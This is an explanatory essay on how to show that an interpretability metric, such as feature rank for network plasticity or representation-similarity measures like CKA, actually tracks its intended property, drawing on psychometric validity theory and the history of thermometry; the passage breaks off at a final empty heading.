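# How to show that a mechanism metric tracks its property before using it as a criterion

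## What a mechanism metric is and why its reading must vary with the property

A mechanism metric is a number that researchers compute from a trained AI system's internals and treat as a sign of some internal property. They use such metrics because behaviour alone does not show how a model works. Two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle shortcut, as Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper on what interpretability research must achieve before researchers can use it to evaluate models.

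A metric becomes a criterion when someone uses it to make a decision, such as accepting an explanation because the number is high, preferring one model to another, stopping a training run, or rewarding the system for a good reading. The property needs a definition that does not mention the metric, because otherwise no observation could count against the metric. The remaining step is to show that the metric tracks the property, which requires more than a plausible explanation of why it should.

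### An agent, its network and what researchers read from it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by reward. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, that depends on the outcome. Over many thousands of rounds, a training procedure adjusts the agent so that its actions bring in more reward. For example, an agent might play a simple arcade game in which it moves a paddle left or right to return a ball and earns a point for every brick the ball knocks out. The agent sees the last four screens, estimates how many points will follow each possible move, and makes the move with the highest estimate.

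A neural network turns the screens into estimates. It is a stack of layers made up of units, and each layer takes the output of the layer below as its input. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). The result is the unit's activation. Training changes the weights. A layer with 512 units produces 512 activations for every input, and this list is the layer's representation of the input. The later layers receive only this list, not the screen itself.

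Suppose someone wants to know whether a layer represents the direction the ball is travelling. She collects the layer's representations for ten thousand inputs, labels each one "up" or "down", and trains a small model, called a probe, to predict the label from the representation's 512 numbers. The property is that the layer represents the ball's direction, and the mechanism metric is the probe's accuracy on inputs it wasn't trained on.

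Plasticity is a different sort of property: the network's ability to learn new targets from its current weights. It matters in reinforcement learning because the targets keep changing. As the agent improves, it reaches parts of the game it has never seen and has to revise its estimates of future points. An agent that has lost plasticity may still play well but learn slowly, or hardly at all, after the designer reverses the controls. Researchers can test for this directly by reversing the controls, continuing the training, and comparing the agent's progress with that of a fresh network. But each test requires a training run, so a measurement from inside the network that takes less compute would be useful. One candidate is feature rank, an estimate of how many independent directions a layer's activations use. The claim is that the network is better able to learn something new when the layer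 uses more directions.

### The standard and the argument from Bayes' rule

A mechanism metric M may serve as a criterion for a property P only after someone has shown that M differs, in the claimed direction, between conditions in which P differs.

Those conditions form a contrast, and the researcher has to know from a source other than M that P differs between them. For plasticity, the contrast might be between agents that quickly relearn the game with reversed controls and agents that do not. She has to predict the direction in which M will differ before she collects the data, because otherwise she can count any difference as a success. Anything besides P that can change M is a nuisance factor, such as the width of the layer, the length of training, or the choice of screens on which she computes M.

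Bayes' rule gives the reason for the standard. Say that an agent passes if its reading lies above some mark. Let *a* be the share of agents with P that pass, *b* the share of agents without P that pass, and π the probability one gave to P before looking. After a pass, the probability of P is

Pr(P | pass) = *a*π / (*a*π + *b*(1 − π)).

A pass multiplies the odds on P by *a*/*b*, so we can't tell how strongly a pass supports P from the pass rate among agents that have the property alone. We also need the pass rate among agents that lack it. The results for three invented metrics, with π at 0.5, are as follows.

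| How the metric behaves | Pass rate with P | Pass rate without P | Probability of P after a pass | Probability of P after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reading either way | 95% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Differs as claimed | 95% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Differs in reverse | 20% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A researcher who tried both metrics only on agents that relearn well would find a 95% pass rate for the useless one and the good one, so she could not tell them apart. She also needs to test agents that lack the property. Researchers leave these agents out because they usually try a new metric on systems they already find interesting.

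Her confidence after a pass also depends on her prior, π. If she was already 90% sure that her agent was plastic, a pass on the useless metric leaves her 90% sure, and she may wrongly credit the metric for that confidence. A pass on the good metric would raise it to about 99%. If the property is rare, with π at 0.1, a pass on even the good metric raises her confidence only to about 51%, so a metric that has passed its contrast can still be a weak basis for a decision about a single agent.

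Real metrics give a number rather than a pass or fail, so someone has to choose the pass mark. If a metric's readings have the same distribution with and without P, the pass rates *a* and *b* are equal at every pass mark, so no choice of mark helps.

### Constant, anti-correlated and reversing metrics

A constant metric gives the same value whether or not the property is present. This happens when the metric is at its maximum, or when it depends on something that every agent in the study shares. It can also happen with a probe that has enough capacity to learn almost any labelling of the inputs, which is why careful studies also train the probe on random labels as a control task. If a laboratory selects models by a constant metric, its choice is random with respect to the property, or depends on whatever nuisance factor causes the small remaining differences.

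An anti-correlated metric moves in the opposite direction from the one the claim predicts. Suppose that in every game anyone tries, agents with higher feature rank relearn worse. In the bottom row of the table, a fail raises the probability of P to 0.8, so one could still forecast with the metric by inverting it. But the readings contradict the explanation that a network learns readily because its layer uses many directions. Something else must link rank to relearning, perhaps longer training that raises rank while reducing the ability to relearn. Until someone finds that link, nobody can say where the inverted rule will stop working.

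A sign reversal, in which the metric correlates positively with the property in one setting and negatively in another, is worse for the user. Suppose half of all agents have the property. In the paddle game, 80% of agents with the property and 20% of those without it pass, and these percentages are swapped in a maze game. An agent that passes then has a 0.8 probability of having the property if it was tested in the paddle game, and 0.2 if it was tested in the maze. A user who doesn't know which game a reading came from, and thinks both equally likely, is back at 0.5. So is a user who knows the reading came from a third game, if nobody has checked the metric there. She can find the sign in that game by measuring the property directly, but she then no longer needs the metric for the agents she has measured.

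Pooling can also hide a reversal. If a data set has equal numbers of agents from the paddle game and the maze, half of the agents with P pass and so do half of those without it, so the metric looks constant. If 70% of the agents come from the paddle game, the pass rates are 62% with P and 38% without it, and the metric looks weak but sound. The pooled rates don't describe what happens in either game in either case.

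### Known groups and the burden of proof

Psychologists worked through this problem long before there were trained networks to look into. A score on an anxiety test is also a number that stands in for something nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out what would justify reading it that way. Their paper grew out of a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what publishers should investigate before they release a test. For some tests the answer was simple. An employer who uses a block-stacking test to predict job performance needs only the correlation between the two. But where no outside yardstick fully defines the quality in question, the tester has to defend an interpretation, and Cronbach and Meehl called this construct validation. (What they call a criterion is the outside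 yardstick, such as a psychiatrist's rating, and not a metric that decides something.)

Of the methods Cronbach and Meehl list, comparing groups comes closest to the standard for mechanism metrics. If the theory of a construct predicts that two groups differ, one can check whether the test separates them. For example, Thurstone and Chave's scale of attitudes toward the church gave different scores for church members and people who did not attend. The scale was not meant to measure attendance, but Cronbach and Meehl write that a failure to find the difference would have seriously challenged it. They also warn against too close a match, since a few churchgoers dislike the church. An intelligence item that correlated .95 with age among schoolchildren would likewise be suspect. By the same reasoning, a plasticity metric that follows the number of training steps almost perfectly probably measures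 training steps.

Another method is to test the same people twice, which Cronbach and Meehl find more informative when the experimenter has intervened between the tests than when events simply took their course. An experimenter can also try to induce a state in people for one task and the opposite state for another, then compare each person's scores. In the most drastic case they cite, Porteus found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery but no worse on conventional verbal tests, and he argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of planning. A researcher studying a network can copy it, damage one copy and leave the other intact, which no psychologist can do with a patient. Coaching that improves a pupil's thinking should raise an intelligence score, but if coaching raises the score without improving schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intelligence. Training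 methods can likewise change a metric with or without changing the property it is meant to measure.

Group differences are only one kind of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl consider. They hold that making clear what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs, and they call the system of these laws a nomological network. The laws may connect observable quantities with one another, a construct with observables, or one construct with another, but at least some must involve observables. In their example, a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further findings, such as a correlation of .68 with an established anxiety scale and almost none with vocational aims, would favor the anxiety interpretation.

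The network also explains how an instrument can become more trustworthy than the standard by which people first judged it. People first accepted the thermometer because its readings roughly matched their sense of warmth. It then gave more regular results than touch, for instance in melting points, and kinetic theory later explained why mercury expands. Nobody now uses touch to correct a thermometer. A mechanism metric could in principle also become more trustworthy than the crude relearning test first used to validate it, but only if it initially agrees with that test.

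When an expected difference fails to appear, Cronbach and Meehl allow three readings: the test does not measure the construct, the theory that predicted the difference is wrong, or the experiment did not test the prediction properly. If rank fails to separate agents that relearn from agents that do not, rank may be a bad metric, plasticity may have little to do with independent directions, or the reversed controls may have been too easy to separate the agents. A researcher may favor the reading she thinks most likely, but if she rescores the test or changes the theory, she needs new data to support the change. The same requirement applies to reversing the sign of a metric that turns out to be anti-correlated with its property.

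A practitioner who only wants to use the test has no such latitude, because for her, they write, "the burden of proof is on the test". Until there is evidence that the test is valid, she may take suggestions from it and check them by other means, but she isn't justified in basing final decisions on it. One significant difference is not enough to settle the question, because validity comes in degrees. In their example, a supposed test of creativity correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity.

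### When the method produces the agreement

Cronbach and Meehl gave a philosophy of evidence but few instructions. Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, a chapter of an online handbook of research methods, describes Campbell and Fiske's work four years later as partly an attempt to give researchers a procedure they could use.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) starts from the premise that every test combines a trait with a method. Part of any score reflects the trait, and part reflects the method, such as the form of the questionnaire or the habits of the rater. Measuring one trait by one method gives no way to separate the two parts, so the paper calls for measuring several traits, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table. For convergent validity, two methods aimed at the same trait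 should agree well above chance. Discriminant validity requires that a test not measure what it was not built to measure, and the evidence for it comes from three further comparisons. Two methods aimed at the same trait should agree more closely than measurements that share neither trait nor method. They should also agree more closely than measurements of different traits by the same method. Finally, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods one uses.

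Published data did badly by these rules. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of honesty correlated only .12 with a word-association test of honesty, but .74 with the same classmates' ratings of courtesy. The children had evidently formed a general opinion of each other and used it to rate every trait. Animal research had a similar problem. In Anderson's 1937 study of drives, hunger and thirst as measured in an activity wheel correlated .87, about as strongly as either measure correlated with itself on a second occasion (.83 and .92). Hunger in the wheel and hunger in an obstruction box correlated only .48. The wheel scores mostly reflected the animals' tendency to run in a wheel, whichever drive was being tested.

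A metric's reading can depend on the network's architecture, the chosen layer and the batch of inputs, just as a reading from an activity wheel can depend on the wheel. Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as regions of one scale, which runs from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different ones (validity). So if two formulas for feature rank agree on the same activations, that is evidence of little more than reliability. To meet Campbell and Fiske's requirements, a researcher would have to measure plasticity and at least one other property, such as the agent's current skill at the game, each from both activations and behaviour. The plasticity measure taken from activations should then follow the speed of relearning more closely than it follows the agent's score. If it follows the score more closely, it is an indirect measure of skill.

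Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Whether covariation is enough

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) think that validity theory had focused on the wrong questions. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's outcomes. How the attribute relates to other attributes is then irrelevant to validity, and validation research should study the process by which the attribute affects the score. In *Validity and Truth*, the same three researchers define a test as valid for an attribute if and only if its scores measure that attribute. Whether this is true depends on what "measure" means,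 and they show that the meaning differs with the theory of measurement one adopts.

Borsboom and his co-authors disagree fundamentally with Cronbach and Meehl. Cronbach and Meehl hold that the network of laws gives a construct its meaning, and that a researcher keeps using the construct for as long as predictions come true, without ever proving it correct. Borsboom and his co-authors argue that the attribute either exists or does not, and that no pattern of correlations can substitute for its effect on the score.

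This matters for the paddle-playing agents. Suppose that long training lowers both feature rank and plasticity, and that neither affects the other. Feature rank then separates plastic agents from rigid ones in the claimed direction whenever the agents differ in length of training. Cronbach and Meehl would count each success in the metric's favour, though they would want more varied predictions before trusting it. Under the causal account, the metric is invalid however often it succeeds. To test this, one can restore plasticity without changing the length of training and see whether feature rank changes.

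Many people who propose mechanism metrics believe that low rank makes a network slow to learn, but they rarely address what this implies for using rank as a measure. If they are right, rank affects plasticity, whereas the 2004 definition requires plasticity to affect rank. Rank would then be a possible cause of plasticity, useful for forecasting and perhaps for treatment, but not a measure of it. This hardly matters for a rule about when to stop training, but it matters a good deal when someone raises the rank and reports that plasticity has gone up.

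Requiring a metric's reading to vary with the property is weaker than the causal account's requirement that the property cause the variation, because a common cause could change both. A causally valid metric should still meet the weaker requirement unless a nuisance factor cancels the property's effect. Variation in the reading is weak evidence of causation when agents differ in plasticity for unknown reasons, but much stronger evidence when the researcher compares copies of one agent that differ only because she changed their plasticity.

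### Nomological networks for AI systems

The dispute has recently returned in research on large language models. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) asks what would justify saying that a benchmark measures reasoning. He compares Cronbach and Meehl's account with the causal account and with a third, from Messick and Kane, in which validity depends on whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they make of it. He argues that Messick and Kane's approach gives little help in working out what reasoning is, and that the causal account assumes too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute beyond behaving in certain ways.

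Freiesleben instead starts with the network of relations and then builds the tests. For reasoning, he uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported model of human mental abilities in which reasoning comprises narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and has specific relations to other abilities. The researcher builds a benchmark for each task, checks that independent benchmarks for the same task agree, combines them into a reasoning score, and then compares scores across many models. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. If they don't follow this pattern, the researcher must revise either the benchmarks or the theory. Freiesleben concedes that the data can't settle which, but he would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since machine learning has only begun to design them with care. He also sees a practical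 advantage over psychology, because it is easy to run dozens of tests on the same model but hard to put the same people through that many.

A weakness of the proposal, which he acknowledges, is that a theory of human abilities may not describe language models. If reasoning and working memory did not vary together in these models, the benchmark might be good and the theory wrong.

Freiesleben writes about scores on outputs, and his case against the causal account is somewhat weaker for measurements inside the network. He considers the reply that interpretability research could find the inner structures the causal account needs, and answers that its findings so far concern narrow matters, such as how a network handles a single place name or addition, not anything as broad as reasoning. But plasticity in a game-playing agent is a much narrower property than reasoning. An experimenter can define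 it by a training run and try to raise or lower it. Since experimenters can investigate the causal question for properties like this, there is less reason to settle for coherence among correlations.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on probing, from a website that sets out validity criteria for interpretability claims, applies the same tools to an internal metric. It lists seven things that should hold if a model represents a concept: a probe can recover the concept, the model uses the direction the probe found, identifiable weights produce it, the representation carries through the layers in a predictable way, accuracy exceeds what random labels give, the probe works on new kinds of text, and a change along that direction changes behaviour. A successful probe confirms the first by definition. The case study describes the rest as tested sometimes or hardly ever, and its version of Campbell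 and Fiske's matrix, for two concepts and three methods, has a question mark in every cell that should hold a correlation. It cites no count of papers for these judgements, so they are an informed reader's impression of the field rather than a survey.

A failed probe can be ambiguous, although the case study treats it as informative. As the case study acknowledges, a linear probe can only draw straight boundaries, so it may miss concepts that the network stores nonlinearly. The case study already treats a successful probe as ambiguous, because a concept may be recoverable from almost any space with enough dimensions. To interpret either result with Bayes' rule, we need to know how often the probe passes when the property is present and how often it passes when the property is absent. Both rates are unknown, and only a comparison of cases with and without the property can supply them.

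Lee and colleagues ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they give a hypothetical example of a claim that looks well supported only because the data lack the right contrast. A model translating English into Spanish has to choose a gender for "the doctor". In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that drives the choice of the masculine article fires on exactly those sentences, and a researcher reports that the model infers gender from profession. But the neuron might respond to men regardless of profession, in which case its firing is no evidence of bias. To distinguish the two explanations, she needs sentences about women who are doctors or men who are not, because more sentences about male doctors would fit both.

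## Defining the property and finding conditions in which it differs

To test the neuron in the translation model, the researcher needed sentences in which the doctor was a woman, which anyone can identify by reading. Nobody can identify a plastic network just by looking at it, so before she can compare one with a rigid network, she needs a definition of plasticity that leaves out feature rank.

### A definition of plasticity

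Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, take plasticity to be a network's ability to update its predictions in response to a wide range of learning signals, on the kind of inputs it met in training. They write it as

P(θ) = b − E[ℓ(θ\*)], where θ\* = O(θ, ℓ).

θ stands for the network's current weights. ℓ is a loss function, here the average squared error between the network's predictions and a set of target values, and the researcher draws the targets at random. O is the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, which she runs for a fixed number of steps, and θ\* is the set of weights it arrives at. E is the average over many random draws of targets. The baseline b is the loss of a trivial predictor that gives the same answer for every input, which for squared error is the variance of the targets. P therefore measures how far below the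 trivial loss the network can get in the time allowed.

Suppose the baseline b is 1.0. Copies of a freshly initialised network reach a mean loss of 0.10 after training on random targets, so its plasticity is 0.90. Copies taken late in the network's training reach a mean loss of 0.45, so its plasticity has fallen to 0.55. Lyle and colleagues define the loss of plasticity as the later value minus the initial one, which here is −0.35. The baseline cancels out of this difference. If b were 2.0, the two values would be 1.90 and 1.55, and the difference would still be −0.35.

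The formula doesn't include rank, inactive units or the size of the weights, so any of these could turn out to be unrelated to P. The definition also separates plasticity from capacity and generalisation, which people easily confuse with it. Capacity is the range of functions that an architecture could represent. A network with a billion weights has a great deal of capacity, but if all its units have saturated, so that their outputs no longer respond to changes in the weights, gradient descent can't train it to use that capacity. As for generalisation, several earlier studies found that networks generalise worse to new data after overfitting to a small data set early on. Such a network could still have a high P, because P measures only how well the network fits new targets on familiar inputs. Lyle and colleagues prefer this formulation partly because many reinforcement learning problems have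 no natural division into training and test data.

A value of P is specific to an optimiser, a number of steps and a distribution of targets. When Lyle and colleagues plotted one network's learning curves on new targets, copies from late in training learned more slowly but did not get stuck at a high loss. With more steps, the same network might therefore seem to have lost less plasticity. They also concede that other targets might give different values. They chose nearly uniformly random targets because they think these capture a more universal notion of plasticity than any particular family of future tasks would.

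### Measuring plasticity directly

To apply the definition, Lyle and colleagues trained deep Q-networks (DQNs), a common type of agent that estimates future reward for each action, much as the paddle-playing agent does. The tasks were simple and made from image collections. The agent sees a picture from one of ten classes, picks one of ten actions and, in the basic version, earns a reward if the action matches the class. Every 5,000 steps, they paused training and copied the weights. They trained the copy for 2,000 steps on each of ten random functions, starting from the same weights each time, and recorded the final losses. They then resumed the agent's training from the saved weights, so the test didn't affect the agent.

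Ten functions at 2,000 steps each come to 20,000 steps, four times the 5,000 training steps between tests.

To make a random function, they pass each input through another freshly initialised network, multiply the output by 100,000 and take the sine. The multiplication turns tiny differences between outputs into large differences in angle, so the targets are effectively random. They then add an offset equal to the current network's mean prediction. As an agent improves, its estimates of future reward drift away from zero, whereas a fresh network's outputs stay close to zero. If the targets were centred on zero, the fresh network would start nearer to them and would look more plastic for a reason unrelated to its ability to learn. So even the direct measurement has nuisance factors, and the offset removes one of them.

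### Four sources of contrast

With a definition in hand, the researcher can look for conditions in which the property differs. She has four main ways to get them.

| Source of contrast | Example for plasticity | Cost | What else is likely to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases built so that she knows the property | A network whose units she has forced to a constant output | Little to build, more to check | Whatever else the construction alters; the case may resemble nothing that arises in training |
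| Known groups | Fresh networks and networks at the end of training | Almost none | Everything that training alters, such as skill, weight size and output scale |
| Interventions on the property | Two copies of one agent, with the last layer reset in one | Paired training runs and a direct test of the effect | Side effects of the intervention, such as lost skill |
| Direct measurement | Saved networks sorted by P | Several times the cost of training | Length of training, and any flaw in the measurement itself |

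Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) use built cases throughout *ReSi*, a benchmark for measures of how similar two networks' representations are. In one test, they train some models on correct labels, some on partly random labels and others on entirely random ones. A good measure should find two models from the same group more alike than two from different groups. They check the models' performance to confirm that each group has learned as intended, and change the training where it hasn't. They concede that they can't fully control what a model learns, and that two models with identical behaviour may differ internally.

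Researchers can also build their own theory into a test case they construct. If they make a network rigid by silencing its units, a count of silent units will distinguish it from a plastic network, whether or not networks usually lose plasticity that way. Lyle and colleagues report that networks often lose plasticity without any saturated units. The same risk arises when researchers generate synthetic data with known features to test sparse autoencoders, which split a representation into parts.

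Known groups take the least compute to obtain, since an untrained network needs no training, but they tend to make the test too easy. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) compared 27 representations of speech with the acoustic arrangement of vowels, which phoneticians can measure from a recording without any of the models. On a scale where perfect recovery scores 1.00, pre-trained models had a median score of 0.90 and untrained copies of their architectures 0.50. Three similarity measures ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Without the untrained networks and other controls, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91, so much of the original agreement came from the wide gap between trained models and controls. A plasticity metric that separates fresh networks from ones that have lost plasticity may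 likewise be uninformative about two networks halfway through training, which is when someone would want to use it.

Interventions offer tighter control, provided that they work. Lyle and colleagues tested several proposed methods for preserving plasticity. Resetting the last layer and layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within each layer, both helped. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, and resetting only the optimiser's internal state did not. A researcher who assumed that weight decay raises plasticity would have compared conditions that did not differ in plasticity, then blamed the metric for not showing a difference. Researchers therefore need to confirm an intervention's effect by measuring the property directly. They also need to check for side effects, because methods that perturb the weights often interfered with the agent's learning of its main task.

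Careful matching can remove some nuisance factors. Lyle and colleagues tested whether gradient descent in particular makes a network harder to train, or whether any movement away from the initial weights does the same. They started two runs from the same weights. One followed gradient descent, and the other took steps of the same size in random directions. The loss surface for new targets became more sharply curved in both runs, but the curvature in its sharpest directions grew much faster under gradient descent. Because the step sizes matched, they can't explain this difference.

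Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, adds a third condition. Han studies groups of cooperating language models that follow rules for sharing information, such as counting two copies of one news story as a single source. To produce cases in which a rule has certainly failed, Han replays a run up to the step where the rule applies and continues it in three ways: unchanged, with the rule broken, and with the rule restored. Han replays the run because the models would write different text if the whole system ran again, and that might change the outcome. The system still gave the right answer in 43 of the 72 runs in which Han broke a rule about which evidence to accept, so the answers alone could not show whether the rule had been broken. A researcher could apply the same design to plasticity by copying an agent, lowering its plasticity and then restoring it. A sound metric should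 fall and then recover.

Direct measurement needs no manipulation, since networks already differ in plasticity. But networks with a low P will mostly come from late in training, so she should compare networks from different runs at the same step. The measurement can also be consistently wrong. Khaous and Wisniewski split their vowel recordings in half, and the two halves gave almost the same arrangement, with a median reliability of 0.997. They add that if their software had misjudged a resonance by an octave in every recording, both halves would contain the error and the reliability would be just as high.

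### The reverse contrast

A metric that separates plastic from rigid networks may also respond to other factors. For example, the feature rank of a 512-unit layer can't exceed 100 when computed from 100 inputs, but it could reach 512 when computed from 1,000, even though the weights, and therefore the network's plasticity, are the same. The reverse contrast checks for this by holding the property fixed and varying the nuisance factors one at a time. The metric passes if its value doesn't change.

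In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) apply both kinds of contrast to measures of how different two representations are. In terms they borrow from statistical testing, a measure has sensitivity if it responds to changes that matter, and specificity if it does not respond to changes that don't matter. They focus on three measures. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two networks' patterns of similarity between inputs. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds directions in the two representations along which the activations correlate. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance.

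For the sensitivity test, they deleted principal components, the directions along which activations vary, from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They trained a probe on what was left to classify sentences as positive or negative in sentiment. They counted a change as detectable once the measure gave a larger distance than its average between two networks that differ only in their random starting weights. CKA did not pass that threshold until they had deleted 97% of the components, by which time the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%.

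The specificity test used five pairs of BERT models trained from different random starting weights. Such networks make very similar predictions, so their seventh layers should be close. PWCCA put these two layers further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, distinguishing the other network's seventh layer from layers three steps away. Procrustes did so only for layers four or five steps apart.

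So CKA failed on sensitivity and PWCCA on specificity. But the specificity test assumed that random starting weights make no important difference, and Ding and colleagues then showed that this is partly false. A hundred copies of BERT, fine-tuned on the same task from different random seeds, perform about equally well on familiar sentences, but their accuracy on a set of trick sentences ranges from 0 to nearly 60%. All three distances correlated with these differences, PWCCA most strongly, so some of PWCCA's apparent noise reflected real differences in function. Because the property varied even though the experimenters held the training recipe fixed, a reverse contrast needs independent evidence that the property stayed the same.

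They replaced intuition with a measured function, such as a probe's accuracy. They take the representation with the highest accuracy in a set as the reference. For every other representation, they compute its distance from the reference and its difference in accuracy, then correlate the two. A distance measure scores well if it responds to changes that affect the function and not to other changes. The table gives the results of the deletion test and some of the rank correlations.

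| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point | Correlation: layer depth | Correlation: deletion | Correlation: fine-tuning seed | Correlation: numerical stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

No measure is best on every test, but Procrustes is always close to the best. All three are nearly useless on the last test, where both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied and the function was accuracy on sentences that require reasoning about numbers.

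The formulas explain part of this pattern. Take two representations that vary along the same four directions. The spread of the first along them is 10, 3, 3 and 3, and that of the second is 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the second has almost lost three of its directions. The distance by canonical correlation is exactly zero, because it ignores stretching and shrinking. CKA works with squared spreads, λ² and μ², and gives a similarity of

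Σλ²μ² / √(Σλ⁴ · Σμ⁴) ≈ 0.988,

which is a distance of only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest direction swamps the others. Procrustes, after the usual normalisation, gives about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 2. Ding and colleagues think that its more even treatment of large and small directions may account for its steadier results.

### Later tests of the same measures

Later researchers have varied factors that Ding and colleagues did not. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that started with two identical representations and shifted a single data point in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes remained as easy to separate as before. CKA can therefore miss the loss of most components but change sharply because of one outlier. Both failures probably have the same cause, since a single distant point creates a new direction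 of largest variance.

Width and depth are nuisance factors too. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that CKA gives a positive score to two unrelated representations, and that this score grows roughly as *d*/*n*, the width of the layers divided by the number of inputs. With 100 units and 1,000 inputs, it would be about 0.1. Procrustes, which performed most consistently in the 2021 tests, has a similar baseline, so it fails on a factor those tests did not vary. Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

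Gröger and colleagues correct for both by building a reverse contrast into the metric. They shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its representation of one picture is paired with the other network's representation of a different one. This destroys any real correspondence but preserves the widths, the depths and the number of inputs. They repeat the shuffle many times, applying the same search for the best match each time, and count only the part of the real score that exceeds what shuffling usually produces. Other researchers had reported that networks for images and for text grow more alike as they get larger. After the correction, that trend largely disappeared for measures like CKA, which compare representations as a whole, but remained for measures based only on whether two networks agree on which inputs are nearest neighbours.

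The choice of inputs can matter more than any of this. Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much better pre-trained speech models recover the vowel arrangement than simple spectral features do, and found a gap of 0.0545. But if two analysts each pick five English vowel categories at random, the gaps they report differ by 0.146 on average. The number of categories they pick makes no measurable difference. Merging 28 English categories into 12 raised every score, but by 0.12 for the six weakest representations and only 0.03 for the six strongest, so the coarser set made weak representations look closer to strong ones. Khaous and Wisniewski had also predicted that a quick check of which recordings a filter discards would reveal where the filter distorts the comparison, but across 15 languages the check's results were almost uncorrelated with the distortion (0.12).

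In the ReSi benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues ran 24 measures through six tests and found no general winner. CKA came first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs, while Procrustes stayed in the top half. Some of this disagreement arises because similarity hasn't been defined. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which proposed CKA for neural networks, acknowledges that the problem is ill-defined because it isn't clear which aspects of a representation a similarity measure should capture. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains how two models can agree on the order of all distances between inputs, and so pass a test based on nearest neighbours, yet fail one based on CKA only because one model stretches the distances unevenly. An experiment can't settle whether such models are similar, because that depends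 on what the researcher means by the word.

### The circularity objection

This may seem circular, because the researcher can check the metric only if she has another way to find out how plastic a network is, in which case she doesn't need the metric.

The first half of the objection doesn't account for the direct test taking more work than measuring feature rank. She might run the direct test on fifty saved networks and then measure feature rank on fifty thousand. She also needs to learn less from a contrast than she hopes to learn from the metric, because she only has to know which group is more plastic, not by how much.

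The second half is harder to answer, and thermometer makers faced it long before network researchers did. Chang (2004), in *Inventing temperature measurement and scientific progress*, calls it the problem of nomic measurement. Inferring temperature from the height of a mercury column requires the law that connects them, but testing that law requires already knowing the temperatures. The problem mattered in practice because different fluids gave different readings. Lecture notes on the book from NYU reproduce readings from mercury, alcohol and water thermometers, all set to 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point. When the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26. All three separate ice from boiling water perfectly, so comparing those extremes could not have shown which thermometer was accurate in between. The water thermometer even moves in the wrong direction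 from 0 to about 4°C, because water contracts as it warms over that range.

A researcher can't use agreement with touch, which Cronbach and Meehl mentioned, to choose between 44 and 50. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to narrow the choice without assuming any law. He required that thermometers of one type agree when their makers varied details that should not matter. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports that mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass diverged by more than 5°C at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C. This is a reverse contrast, and the researcher can run it before she has settled how to measure the property, because both instruments must be at the same temperature but nobody has to know what it is. Similarly, she can compute feature rank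 for one network from several batches of inputs and reject any version of the metric whose readings disagree widely.

Regnault's test could eliminate bad thermometers but could not prove that the air thermometer was right, and Chang does not claim that it permanently removed the circularity. On his account, people begin with a standard they have some reason to trust, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. The offset that Lyle and colleagues added to their targets is a small correction of this kind. The history of temperature shows that a rough standard can be enough to start validation, contrary to the objection's assumption that the standard must be perfect from the outset.

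### Beyond the range of calibration

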